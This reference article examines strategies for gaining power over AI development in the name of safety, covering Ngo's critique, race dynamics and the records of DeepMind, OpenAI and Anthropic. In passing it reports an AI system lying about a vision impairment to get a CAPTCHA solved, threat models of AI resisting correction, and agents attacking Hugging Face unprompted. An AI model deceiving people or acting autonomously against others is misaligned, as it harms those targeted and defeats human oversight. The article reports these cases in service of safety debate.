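# Gaining power to make AI safe: the strategies and the case against them

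## What it means to accumulate power for AI safety

A power-accumulating strategy for AI safety is a plan to gain influence over the development of advanced artificial intelligence now and use that influence later to make the technology safer. People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe have pursued this strategy by founding AI companies, taking jobs or board seats in them, and working on government policy. Others have sketched ways for one careful group to gain decisive control over the technology. Critics inside and outside the field argue that such plans often increase the danger they are meant to reduce.

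Much of the argument concerns frontier AI companies, which train some of the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training these models takes enormous computing power and money, so few companies do it, and people who want influence over how AI develops tend to seek it at those companies.

The fear of catastrophe starts from how AI systems are made. Developers train them on data and feedback rather than writing their behavior line by line, and cannot yet reliably check what aims, if any, the training has produced. A system with unintended aims could pursue almost any of them better with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch it off. If it were capable enough, it might get those things and leave people permanently unable to correct it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an introduction from a careers-advice nonprofit,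 opens with a 2023 case in which an AI system could not solve a CAPTCHA, the visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a human worker to solve it. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the system answered that it had a vision impairment. Deceiving someone to complete a task is far from taking control of anything, and many researchers think the larger argument fails somewhere between the two.

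Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and capabilities research aims to make them able to do more. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which is based on its author's intuitions rather than measurements, treats the two as separate curves. In its account, capabilities keep growing exponentially, and more capable models also do better on several measures of alignment, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

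People dispute where one kind of research ends and the other begins. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model toward the answers that score well. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI worked on the technique, which makes models follow instructions better, and their work also led to ChatGPT. *What just happened?*, a later essay on the alignment community, argues more generally that the goal of advancing alignment faster than capabilities is hard to tell apart from looser goals, such as buying time for later alignment work or preventing an overhang (unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could allow sudden progress). The looser goals leave even more room for people to deceive others about what their work is for.

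A race is a contest in which developers or states give up caution for speed because each fears that another will build powerful AI first. A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. A company six months ahead of its rivals can spend three of those months on safety tests and still be in front, whereas a company with no lead falls behind if it waits at all. Many arguments for gaining power are essentially arguments for having enough of a lead to do this kind of safety work.

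### Acquisition and conversion

A theory of change is an explanation of how someone expects an action to lead to an outcome they want. For example, a charity that hands out mosquito nets expects people to sleep under the nets and get bitten less, so that fewer of them die of malaria.

A power-accumulating strategy is a plan to gain power now (acquisition) and use it later to make AI safe (conversion). Power here means the ability to affect what happens with AI, through money, staff, computing power, public office, votes, reputation or a technical lead.

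A plan can succeed at acquiring power and still fail at converting it into safety. A safety researcher may rise to a company's board and then lose every vote that matters. A company may gain a lead and then use it to build a bigger product. People can also judge acquisition early, by revenue, headcount or meetings with ministers, whereas conversion usually lies years off, in circumstances that nobody can describe when the plan begins. People who follow such a plan therefore get regular news about acquisition and very little about conversion, and they could easily mistake acquisition for overall progress.

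A rough way to tell whether a plan depends on power in this sense is to ask whether it would still work if its backers lost all their influence the day after they acted. A plan to win a board seat and vote for caution in five years' time would fail, while a published method for testing AI models would still be useful to anyone who adopted it.

### Ngo's definition

In the technical and philosophical literature, "power-seeking" usually describes AI systems that might gather resources and resist correction. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024), then a governance researcher at OpenAI, applied the term to the AI safety community. He published the post in July 2024 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of that community debates. He called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions which significantly increase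 its power.

The definition describes a tendency, so a single act cannot satisfy it. It also leaves out motive. Ngo omitted it because people who gather power for everyone's good often do the same things as people who gather it for themselves, so outsiders have trouble telling them apart. He wrote that the label does not mean someone is selfish or power-hungry, or even that their strategies are misguided, and that everyone has to seek some power to get anything done. Leaving out motive also fits his further claim that the wider world resists attempts to gain power, whatever the stated reason.

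He gave six examples of what the community does:

- trying to raise a lot of money;
- trying to gain influence within governments, companies and similar bodies;
- trying to control how people shape the values of AI systems;
- favoring people who worry about AI risk when handing out jobs and grants;
- trying to keep information unreleased, such as research or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
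- trying to recruit students, including high school students.

Money and government influence are obvious forms of power. Keeping model weights private is also a form of power, because whoever holds the weights decides who may use the model and on what terms. This is less obvious because defenders of the practice see it as a precaution against misuse.

Ngo also claimed that the AI safety community seeks power more than most other advocacy groups do, for three reasons. First, it is more consequentialist, meaning that its members judge actions by their results, and power is an obvious first goal for someone who reasons back from a desired result. Second, its members feel more urgency and personal responsibility, because many of them believe that the rest of the world will act too late and that somebody needs a central plan. Third, it focuses more on elites who share similar motives. Ngo attributed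 this focus partly to the movement's youth, the habits of its founders, and the abstractness of the risks. In the discussion under the post, he added the movement's rapid growth.

One commenter observed that Ngo's point about consequentialism depends on the goal. Someone who wants to maximize the good in the world can always use more power, but someone who wants to design one safe system has a reason to use as few resources as possible. Ngo's claim therefore fits a narrow research program much less well than it fits the open-ended goal of making sure that AI goes well for humanity, which many in the community hold.

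Ngo called all of this description rather than judgment, and said that urgency and consequentialism are often appropriate.

### Hard cases

The case that Ngo's readers pressed hardest was that of Alice, who goes to a networking event hoping to meet somebody who can help her get a job in housing policy. A commenter thought most people would find it ridiculous to call this power-seeking. Ngo replied that one event is not power-seeking, just as one grain of sand is not a heap, but that taking every chance to pitch oneself to the most powerful people in reach is. He compared the AI safety community to a person who does this noticeably more than those around her. The answer is fair as far as it goes, but it makes the definition comparative, so somebody has to judge who does this more than others. Alice's case is clear on the question of dependence, because her plan works only if she gets the job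 and then has influence in it.

The same commenter suspected Ngo of switching between a strong claim, that seeking influence is bad, and a weaker one, that some ways of seeking it have social downsides that people underestimate. Ngo said he held neither view, since he had never called seeking power bad overall, and the downside he meant came from gaining power in general, even when it is done politely.

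Raising money for research is at the top of Ngo's list, but his definition and the two-step test can give different answers about it. Suppose a small group raises a grant, runs an experiment and publishes the result. The group gained power in the form of money and spent it at once, and the result stays useful even if the group dissolves. Now suppose a company or foundation raises money to have a lot of influence when the important decisions are made. That plan works only if it still has the money and the same goals by then. Ngo's definition counts both cases if the sums are large enough.

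Campaigning for a law that binds everyone is harder to classify. Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, cites the campaign group ControlAI's own figures, which are that it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year and that 112 have supported its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risks and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Access to that many legislators is influence within government, so it belongs under Ngo's second example. But once a binding law is in force, courts and officials apply it whether or not the campaigners keep their influence.

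Ngo did not accept that this excuses regulation. He argued that most proposals for AI safety regulation are structurally power-seeking, because they would make AI safety people the judges, openly or in effect, of which models companies may build or release. Whether he is right depends on the law. A licensing agency that needs expert examiners, and finds most of them in the AI safety community, would give that community lasting power, and the scheme's success would depend on how the examiners used it. A fixed prohibition enforced by ordinary courts would give its advocates almost no lasting power.

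Publishing an argument is the approach that depends least on having power later. It may build the author's reputation, which is a form of power, but readers can act on a good argument after they have forgotten who made it. Ngo himself thought that work that informs the public looks much less like power-seeking to outsiders. The exception is an author who publishes mainly so that ministers will call them in a crisis, because they are using the argument to gain power.

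### Disputes over the definition

The post drew more than a hundred comments on LessWrong, many of them about which people it described. One reader doubted that people interested in AI safety form a community, because they include academics as different as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and suggested "Bay Area AI alignment community" instead. A commenter from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, thought even that was too broad. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest grantmaker, could not fund Lightcone because Open Philanthropy's main donor had ruled out grants to groups like Lightcone. He added that he had taken steps to get the effective altruism community, a neighboring movement with many of the same members, to shut down.

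Ngo replied that to an atheist in a small town, Baptists and Episcopalians look like one religious bloc, even if their differences matter a lot to them. He proposed two tests for whether groups share a base of power: how fiercely they fight one another, and how many policies they have in common. He thought the conflicts within AI safety were mild compared with those between AI safety people, AI ethics researchers and the accelerationists who want faster progress. He also said the supposedly separate groups within AI safety regularly worked together on research, public warnings and legislation. He granted that Lightcone was among the least power-seeking organizations in the field. The Lightcone commenter thought he underestimated the hostility.

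Ngo has the stronger argument about how outsiders will react, because outsiders do not distinguish finely among their opponents. But the grouping is a distraction when deciding whether a given plan is wise, because whether a strategy needs its followers to hold power later does not depend on which faction they come from.

Ngo's comparison with other movements is less well supported. A commenter called it an impression rather than a fact, and asked whether Ngo was sure that the Sierra Club, the Club of Rome or the Fabian Society had sought less power. The commenter estimated that environmentalists spent more than $30 million on lobbying in 2023, compared with about $2 million for AI safety lobbying, and counted green parties in 90 countries and in the governing coalitions of five. Another reader asked for a more rigorous comparison with the climate movement. Ngo answered that he had written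 "most other advocacy groups", not all of them, and that he had named specific features because movements differ in too many ways to rank one against another. The commenter replied that environmentalism has the same features, including urgent deadlines and clubs for the elite.

Lobbying totals can't settle the disagreement, because they mostly reflect a movement's size, and Ngo's claim was about how a movement uses the people and money it has. Nobody in the exchange had measured that for either movement, so his ranking remains an informed impression, but the definition doesn't depend on it.

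The sharpest complaints concerned Ngo's employer. He was accusing AI safety advocates of seeking power while working at OpenAI, which one commenter said was seeking more power than any group in history. OpenAI would also gain if the advocates had less influence, and another reader said that much of the behavior on Ngo's list was people trying to stop him and his colleagues. Ngo updated the post to disclose his job and to note that big companies, especially AI companies, are also strongly structurally power-seeking. He explained that he had focused on the safety community because people already take companies' ambitions for granted. His critics doubted that readers had considered OpenAI's ambitions or his position there.

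He left OpenAI that November. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* reported that, in his resignation message, he said unanswered questions about the previous twelve months had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team over concerns about departure from mission*, he also wrote that there was no single main reason, and that the "making AGI" part of the company's mission seemed well on track. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) His departure makes it seem less likely that he wrote the post to serve his employer, though we can't tell from it what influenced him in July. The definition applies to companies as well as to their critics. *What just happened?* describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and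 to a lesser extent Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, as pursuing "enormously power-seeking strategies", and criticizes the alignment community for giving both men the benefit of the doubt for years.

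## The argument for gaining power first

The argument starts from a situation that its defenders say they would not have chosen. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that it might prefer AI progress to slow enough for the change to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected rather than what it hoped for. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

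1. Somebody will build advanced AI whether or not careful people take part.
2. A few actors will decide how it goes.
3. Careful people among those few would lower the risk.
4. They have to gain their power early, because others will compete for it later.
5. They can use it for safety when it matters.

If all five are true, careful people who stay out leave the decisions to people who care less. One sentence of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, contains much of this argument. Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others. The bet depends heavily on the assumption that powerful AI is coming regardless.

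### "Someone else would do it anyway"

Sam Altman gave this reason before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost definitely couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman then proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. The email came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints it.

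The best reason to believe him is that AI progress comes largely from things money can buy. Anthropic says the computing power going into the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. In 2019 several of its future founders worked out scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. In 2023 training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope. If anyone with enough money can expect results, persuading one group to stay out achieves little.

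However, some of the people who predicted the trend also extended it. The team behind the scaling laws later led the training of GPT-3, partly because of what the laws had shown. Computing power grew because people chose to spend money on it, and some of them did so because they had seen the trend. Anthropic acknowledged that its work on AI might bias its view of how fast AI would progress.

One person's refusal to work on AI often does little to slow it. Suppose an AI company offers a job to an engineer who worries about the technology. If she refuses, the company hires the next candidate, who is nearly as good and starts a month later, so AI is hardly delayed. Her refusal may even make things slightly worse if she would have argued for caution inside the company and the other candidate won't. This reasoning holds only if the replacement is about as able, available at about the same time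 and less careful, and if the engineer's choice doesn't change anyone else's.

Founders rarely meet those conditions. A new company attracts money and staff that might have gone elsewhere, and its rivals respond to it. The claim that someone else would have built the same system anyway also leaves out when they would have built it. If they would have built it three years later, then building it now loses three years in which people could have worked on safety.

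The claim can fail badly when many people reason alike. Suppose ten groups could each build some dangerous system, and each thinks every other group has an independent 30% chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one of the other nine builds it is 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%. Each group concludes that holding back would achieve almost nothing, so all ten build it. Now suppose that seven of the other nine are worried groups following the same reasoning, and that they would hold back if they concluded that they should. If those seven held back, only two others might go ahead, and the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a group can be right that its own choice hardly matters and still be wrong to treat the outcome as fixed.

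Ngo thinks something like this happened with ChatGPT. In *What just happened?* he guesses that its makers justified the launch by expecting someone else to do it if they didn't, though he doesn't clearly remember their reasons. He points out that the likeliest others were also researchers who said they were motivated by alignment and who justified their own work in the same way. He calls this a colossal coordination failure. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. This supports Ngo, because it shows that at least one close competitor was willing to wait. But Anthropic's restraint did not keep such a product off the market, which supports the other side.

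Hagy (2023) reported in Fortune that Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity, and that this was why they were racing each other to build a superintelligence aligned with human interests. Their shared fear led to two competing companies.

Ngo advises people to choose as if they were choosing for a much wider group, because others may copy them or reason along the same lines. He considers it worse for people to underestimate their influence than to overestimate it. He compares many arguments about marginal impact to the reasoning of an investor who thinks the stock market is in a bubble but plans to buy now and sell before the crash. Other investors are trying to do the same, and each purchase makes the bubble bigger.

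That advice can only restrain people who share the worry. If a worried group holds back, others like it may follow, but a company or government that sees no danger will carry on. The argument that someone else would build it anyway is therefore weakest when most capable developers are worried about AI, and it gets stronger as indifferent developers catch up. By that standard, the argument is stronger now than it was in 2015, probably in part because people acted on it then.

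### Alexander's fossil fuel comparison

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander described the same problem across the whole AI safety movement. He asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community", in which Exxon and Shell worked on fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace worked on fossil fuel safety, and they all went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, and safety advocates had helped to found and fund the leading AI companies. Many of these advocates believed that unaligned AI could end the world and that the best hope was to delay it, yet they were friendly with the people building it.

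Alexander argued that a campaign against AI companies would hurt the wrong ones, because shaming works best where leaders and staff already care about safety. At the time, that meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies slowed down, the lead would pass to companies like Facebook, whose chief executive had called warnings about existential risk irresponsible. Alexander asked whether people would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He expected OpenAI would at least try whatever alignment methods existed by then, even if doing so took some extra time and money.

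Alexander also listed what safety advocates would lose by turning on the AI companies, which he saw little reason to do. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly toward safety work, and a hostile campaign might make them see its advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Some companies were willing to discuss common rules on publishing dangerous results, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had talked of slowing down as superintelligence got close.

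The argument is quite sensitive to the dates. Alexander said that he had made them up, and that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might allow far better alignment methods. He also gave examples of governments stopping an industry, such as the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power. He thought the biggest obstacle to doing the same with AI was China, which American rules would not bind. When he said that a treaty with China would be difficult, AI policy people asked him whether a treaty was really harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

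His case for keeping friendly relations with existing companies supports founding new ones much less. He thought OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind, so its founders could not say they were avoiding one. He also found no plan for conversion. When he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they said somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be a secret.

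### A few actors, some of them careful

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, made a strong version of the claim that a few actors will decide the outcome. He described a possible "first-mover effect" in a 2008 passage quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo. The future of intelligent life from Earth would depend mainly on the first mind to pass some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, so whoever built that mind would in effect choose for everyone.

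A more modest version requires only that few companies can afford to train the best models and that those companies pull further ahead by using AI to speed up their own research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries about a related outcome, in which AI progresses so fast that somebody seizes power by surprise before laws and courts can respond.

The modest version has more support, because leads at the frontier have been short. The reply to Ngo uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On this index, Meta's openly released Llama 3.1 405B was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024. A year later Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, drew level with OpenAI's o3. Few companies can compete at this level, but when several are this close, one careful company controls little beyond its own actions.

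Anthropic thinks a careful company still helps mainly because safety research needs the strongest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot errors. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, demonstrating this will require large models. Anthropic itself acknowledged the first objection, that research done for safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and described this as a difficult trade-off.

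Another problem is that each group judges its own carefulness. A note in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic each think they have a 5% chance of creating an aligned superintelligence, and that the other has a 2.5% chance. Each then believes the world would be twice as safe if it won, and they can't both be right. The rational response is to share what they know and work out whose approach is better, or whether they can combine the two. The note argues that this wouldn't work with xAI or China because they don't study their systems deeply enough to try to make them aligned. So a group's belief that it is the careful one is a better reason to compete with a developer that ignores the problem than with one that has thought hard about it and disagrees.

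### Gaining power early and using it late

The argument for moving early, rather than waiting to see how the technology develops, is that entry gets more expensive. In 2015 a few well-connected people could start a laboratory and hope to hire many of the best researchers. Once governments and large companies understand what is at stake, a leading position costs billions of dollars, and more people want to control it. At OpenAI this happened within about two years. When it became clear that larger models would need billions, Musk tried to take total control, the other leaders refused, and he left in February 2018.

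Altman also planned to gain standing before asking for constraints. In June 2015, in an exchange printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he proposed holding back a public letter on AI regulation until the new laboratory was under way. He could then present it as the thoughts of someone building the technology, and he suspected that more people would support it. Musk agreed.

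People who gain power early do so when the least is known about how to use it. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form AI's risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers. Many safety advocates, including Anthropic, therefore backed measures that kept options open and prepared for a fast reaction later, such as requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now wants binding rules that would let the government block models that pose unacceptable risks. Waiting for better evidence was reasonable, but anyone who gains power early and plans to use it late has to keep it in the meantime, while rivals compete for it.

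Those who gain power first must also be able to use it for safety when the time comes. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has since published, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that could compromise the safety of humanity, and he wanted the researchers' contracts to refer to it. OpenAI's charter later committed the company to stop competing with and start helping any careful, value-aligned project that came close to building AGI first. In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It also said that if safety proved unsolvable, it would warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

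The advantage of such commitments is that people make them before most of the money and pressure arrive. A warning would also be more believable from a company that stood to lose money by giving it. The first objection is that people who write their own rules can usually change them, and *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* says Anthropic did so in 2026.

### A break-even condition

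Even if each premise is partly true, seeking power could still do more harm than good. The benefit needs several things to go right, whereas the attempt may add risk whether or not it succeeds. A simple inequality, which is this reference's own device and does not come from the literature, compares the two:

**q × m × w × Δ > a**

- q is the chance of gaining the position.
- m is the chance, once the group has the position, that it has enough means left for safety, such as money, staff and computing power.
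- w is the chance, if it has both, that the holders still use those means for the original aim.
- Δ (delta) is the fall in the risk of catastrophe if they do.
- a is the risk that the attempt itself adds, for instance by speeding up a race.

Each chance is conditional on the one before, so multiplying the three gives the chance that the whole plan works. Suppose a group has a 30% chance of becoming a leading developer, a 50% chance of then having enough left for safety, and an 80% chance of still using it that way. The plan then has a 12% chance of working (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8). If success would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25 percentage points, say from 40% to 15%, the expected reduction is three percentage points (0.12 × 0.25). If seeking power adds more than three points of risk, the strategy increases the overall risk of catastrophe.

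These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured any of them. If the attempt adds two points of risk, the plan passes by one point, and a change to a single number can reverse that:

| Change to one number | Expected gain (points) | Net effect if the attempt adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.0 | Risk falls by 1.0 |
| q rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | 6.0 | Risk falls by 4.0 |
| m falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 1.2 | Risk rises by 0.8 |
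| w falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 1.5 | Risk rises by 0.5 |
| Δ falls from 0.25 to 0.10 | 1.2 | Risk rises by 0.8 |

With the original numbers on the left side, doubling the added risk to four points would also make the plan fail, by one point.

Δ can't be larger than the total risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can claim a reduction of at most ten points, so with the same three chances the plan gains at most 1.2 points. People who think the danger is large but avoidable will choose a much higher Δ. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He calls the risk "very elastic" to how hard people try. But he is describing an effort by much of the world, and a group that controls one company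 could bring about only part of it.

Some of the added risk arises even if the attempt fails. A company that never becomes one of the leaders may still have trained researchers, published methods and given its rivals a reason to hurry. A group might also gain power and then use it badly. The added risk, a, includes that harm too, weighted by its likelihood, so a higher q can raise both a and the expected gain.

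The condition can also give the wrong answer if each group applies it only to itself. Suppose five groups use the original numbers, and each attempt adds two points of risk. Each group expects its attempt to remove three points, so all five go ahead. But they are competing for the same few positions, so the chance that at least one group gets a position might be only 60%, which makes the expected reduction six points. If the risks from the five attempts add up, they total ten points. The attempts together then raise the risk of catastrophe by four points, even though each group met the condition.

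## Founding and leading an AI company

The most direct way to gain power over AI is to build it. People who have founded companies for the sake of safety have broadly followed the same plan:

1. Start a company whose stated mission is safe AI.
2. Reach the frontier, because safety research needs strong models and people listen to companies that have them.
3. Use the mission to attract staff and the models to attract money, then spend both on a better model.
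4. Adopt safety practices that rivals feel they have to copy.
5. Be one of the few who decide whether to go on when the technology becomes dangerous.

In this plan, acquiring power is self-reinforcing, since a better model brings in more money, which pays for an even better one. Converting that power into safety has no similar feedback loop. Rivals may ignore a safety practice, and a company can put off the final decision for as long as it judges that the dangerous stage has not arrived.

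### DeepMind

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He had already given talks warning about the risks of AGI, and in 2011 he told LessWrong readers that AI was his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. The founders wanted enough money and computing power to work on AGI for many years. They got both in January 2014 by selling the company to Google.

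In return, Google promised an ethics board. Press reports at the time said the founders had insisted on one, and the terms also reportedly ruled out military use of DeepMind's technology. Google never announced who sat on the board. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without it. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023, and in 2025 it removed from its AI principles a promise not to build weapons.

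Legg had limited power even inside DeepMind. Ngo, who joined in 2018, recalls in *What just happened?* that Hassabis by then held almost all the executive power and that Legg seemed somewhat sidelined. Legg had recently founded a technical safety team and a secretive team working toward AGI, which some colleagues nicknamed the "danger team". Both struggled to recruit because few others at DeepMind took AGI as seriously. This is one former employee's memory, but the sale to Google similarly limited the power of DeepMind as a whole. Google paid for the research and kept the final say, and outsiders had no right to know whether the ethics board ever met.

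### OpenAI and the promise to stop competing

OpenAI's founders feared that Google would control AGI alone, and they wanted a second laboratory strong enough to prevent that. Altman raised this concern in emails to Musk in 2015. In September 2017 another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to both men that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He noted that Musk worried DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create one, and said it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a structure that allowed Musk to do the same.

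OpenAI's founders tried to constrain it partly through its ownership. They set it up as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders to satisfy. By 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so it set up a subsidiary that could pay investors a capped return. In October 2025, two years after the board failed to remove Altman, OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated mission against profit. Former employees and Nobel laureates had campaigned to keep the nonprofit in control, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had scrutinized the plan. Under the resulting compromise, the nonprofit gave up day-to-day management but kept special authority over safety and security.

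OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise was meant to prevent a late race in which nobody had time for safety. If the second-placed company joins the first, the leader no longer has to worry about that rival and can use its lead for testing.

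The promise is weak because OpenAI decides whether its conditions hold. If Google DeepMind announced a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI could answer that the estimate was too high, or that Google DeepMind was too careless to qualify, and nobody could overrule it. OpenAI might sincerely believe this, since developers tend to think they are more careful than their rivals. Keeping the promise would also be especially hard by then, because investors would have put in billions in the hope that OpenAI would win.

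OpenAI has not publicly applied the clause to anyone, and its leaders now describe competition differently. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that developers must keep competing commercially and nationally while they agree on common standards for superintelligence. They want many companies to succeed rather than one to win outright. The charter allowed for a point at which competition should end, but the newer proposal would let it continue, with limits on how far any company may go.

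### Anthropic and the race to the top

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. He has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the new company. Amodei rejected the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because developers can change the odds by how they train, test and release their models. A careful company could therefore lower the risk from its own models, and he thought it could also lower the risk from everyone else's, making the world safer than it would be without Anthropic.

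Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy for influencing other AI companies a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can use, and its responsible practices attract staff, which pushes rivals to match them. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

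That is a plausible way for a company to influence others, but the evidence comes from the person with the most reason to believe it, and he doesn't list the practices or companies. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead rivals about what attracts staff.

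Anthropic also accepted constraints. It is a public benefit corporation, and it created a trust whose members own no shares in the company but can elect directors. In 2023 it promised to hold back models it could not make safe enough, but it weakened that pledge in 2026. Some people in the AI safety community had understood from early conversations that Anthropic would not release models stronger than its rivals', though it never published such a promise. Whatever the founders had meant, that expectation ended in June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed its competitors on many tests. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

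Amodei concedes a "real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works, less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. thezvi takes this as a reason to doubt the strategy. He sees Anthropic as racing toward superintelligence so that it can also lead a race toward better safety, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks the safety standard at the end will still be far too low, which would make this a bad trade, especially when a company could set much the same example from second place.

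### What rivals copied

The safety framework, a document in which a company says what safeguards it will add as its models reach certain capabilities, is the clearest case of a practice that spread. Anthropic published one in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta and xAI published theirs in early 2025, after both had promised to at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments.

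This record partly supports Amodei. His two closest rivals adopted the idea within eight months, and no law required it. But METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was promoting the same idea at the time and helped Anthropic with its version, so some of the credit belongs to an organization that has never trained a frontier model. Meta and xAI acted only after governments asked them to. Hiring pressure probably works best on the companies that need it least, because their applicants already care about safety.

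Companies also copied the form of the framework more readily than its strictness. Google DeepMind allowed itself to treat a release as acceptable partly because rivals already offered similar models with few safeguards, reasoning that one more would add little risk. If every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind never agreed on a threshold at which all three would stop, even though their frameworks addressed many of the same dangers.

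Published risk reports have a similar limitation. thezvi values those from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, because they often reveal things that embarrass the companies. He doubts anyone could write a reporting requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they wanted to. He adds that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy a California law and keeps another for its own decisions.

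### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, asked the whole industry to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

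He had not supported earlier calls to pause. He wrote that researchers would have had little to do with extra time in 2023, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he argued, have enough of the worrying behaviors to be worth studying. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend it on alignment.

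His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

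Amodei wanted the slowdown to leave the American lead intact. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft.

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and said OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he qualified this by saying research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can still use its best model to build the next one without releasing it.

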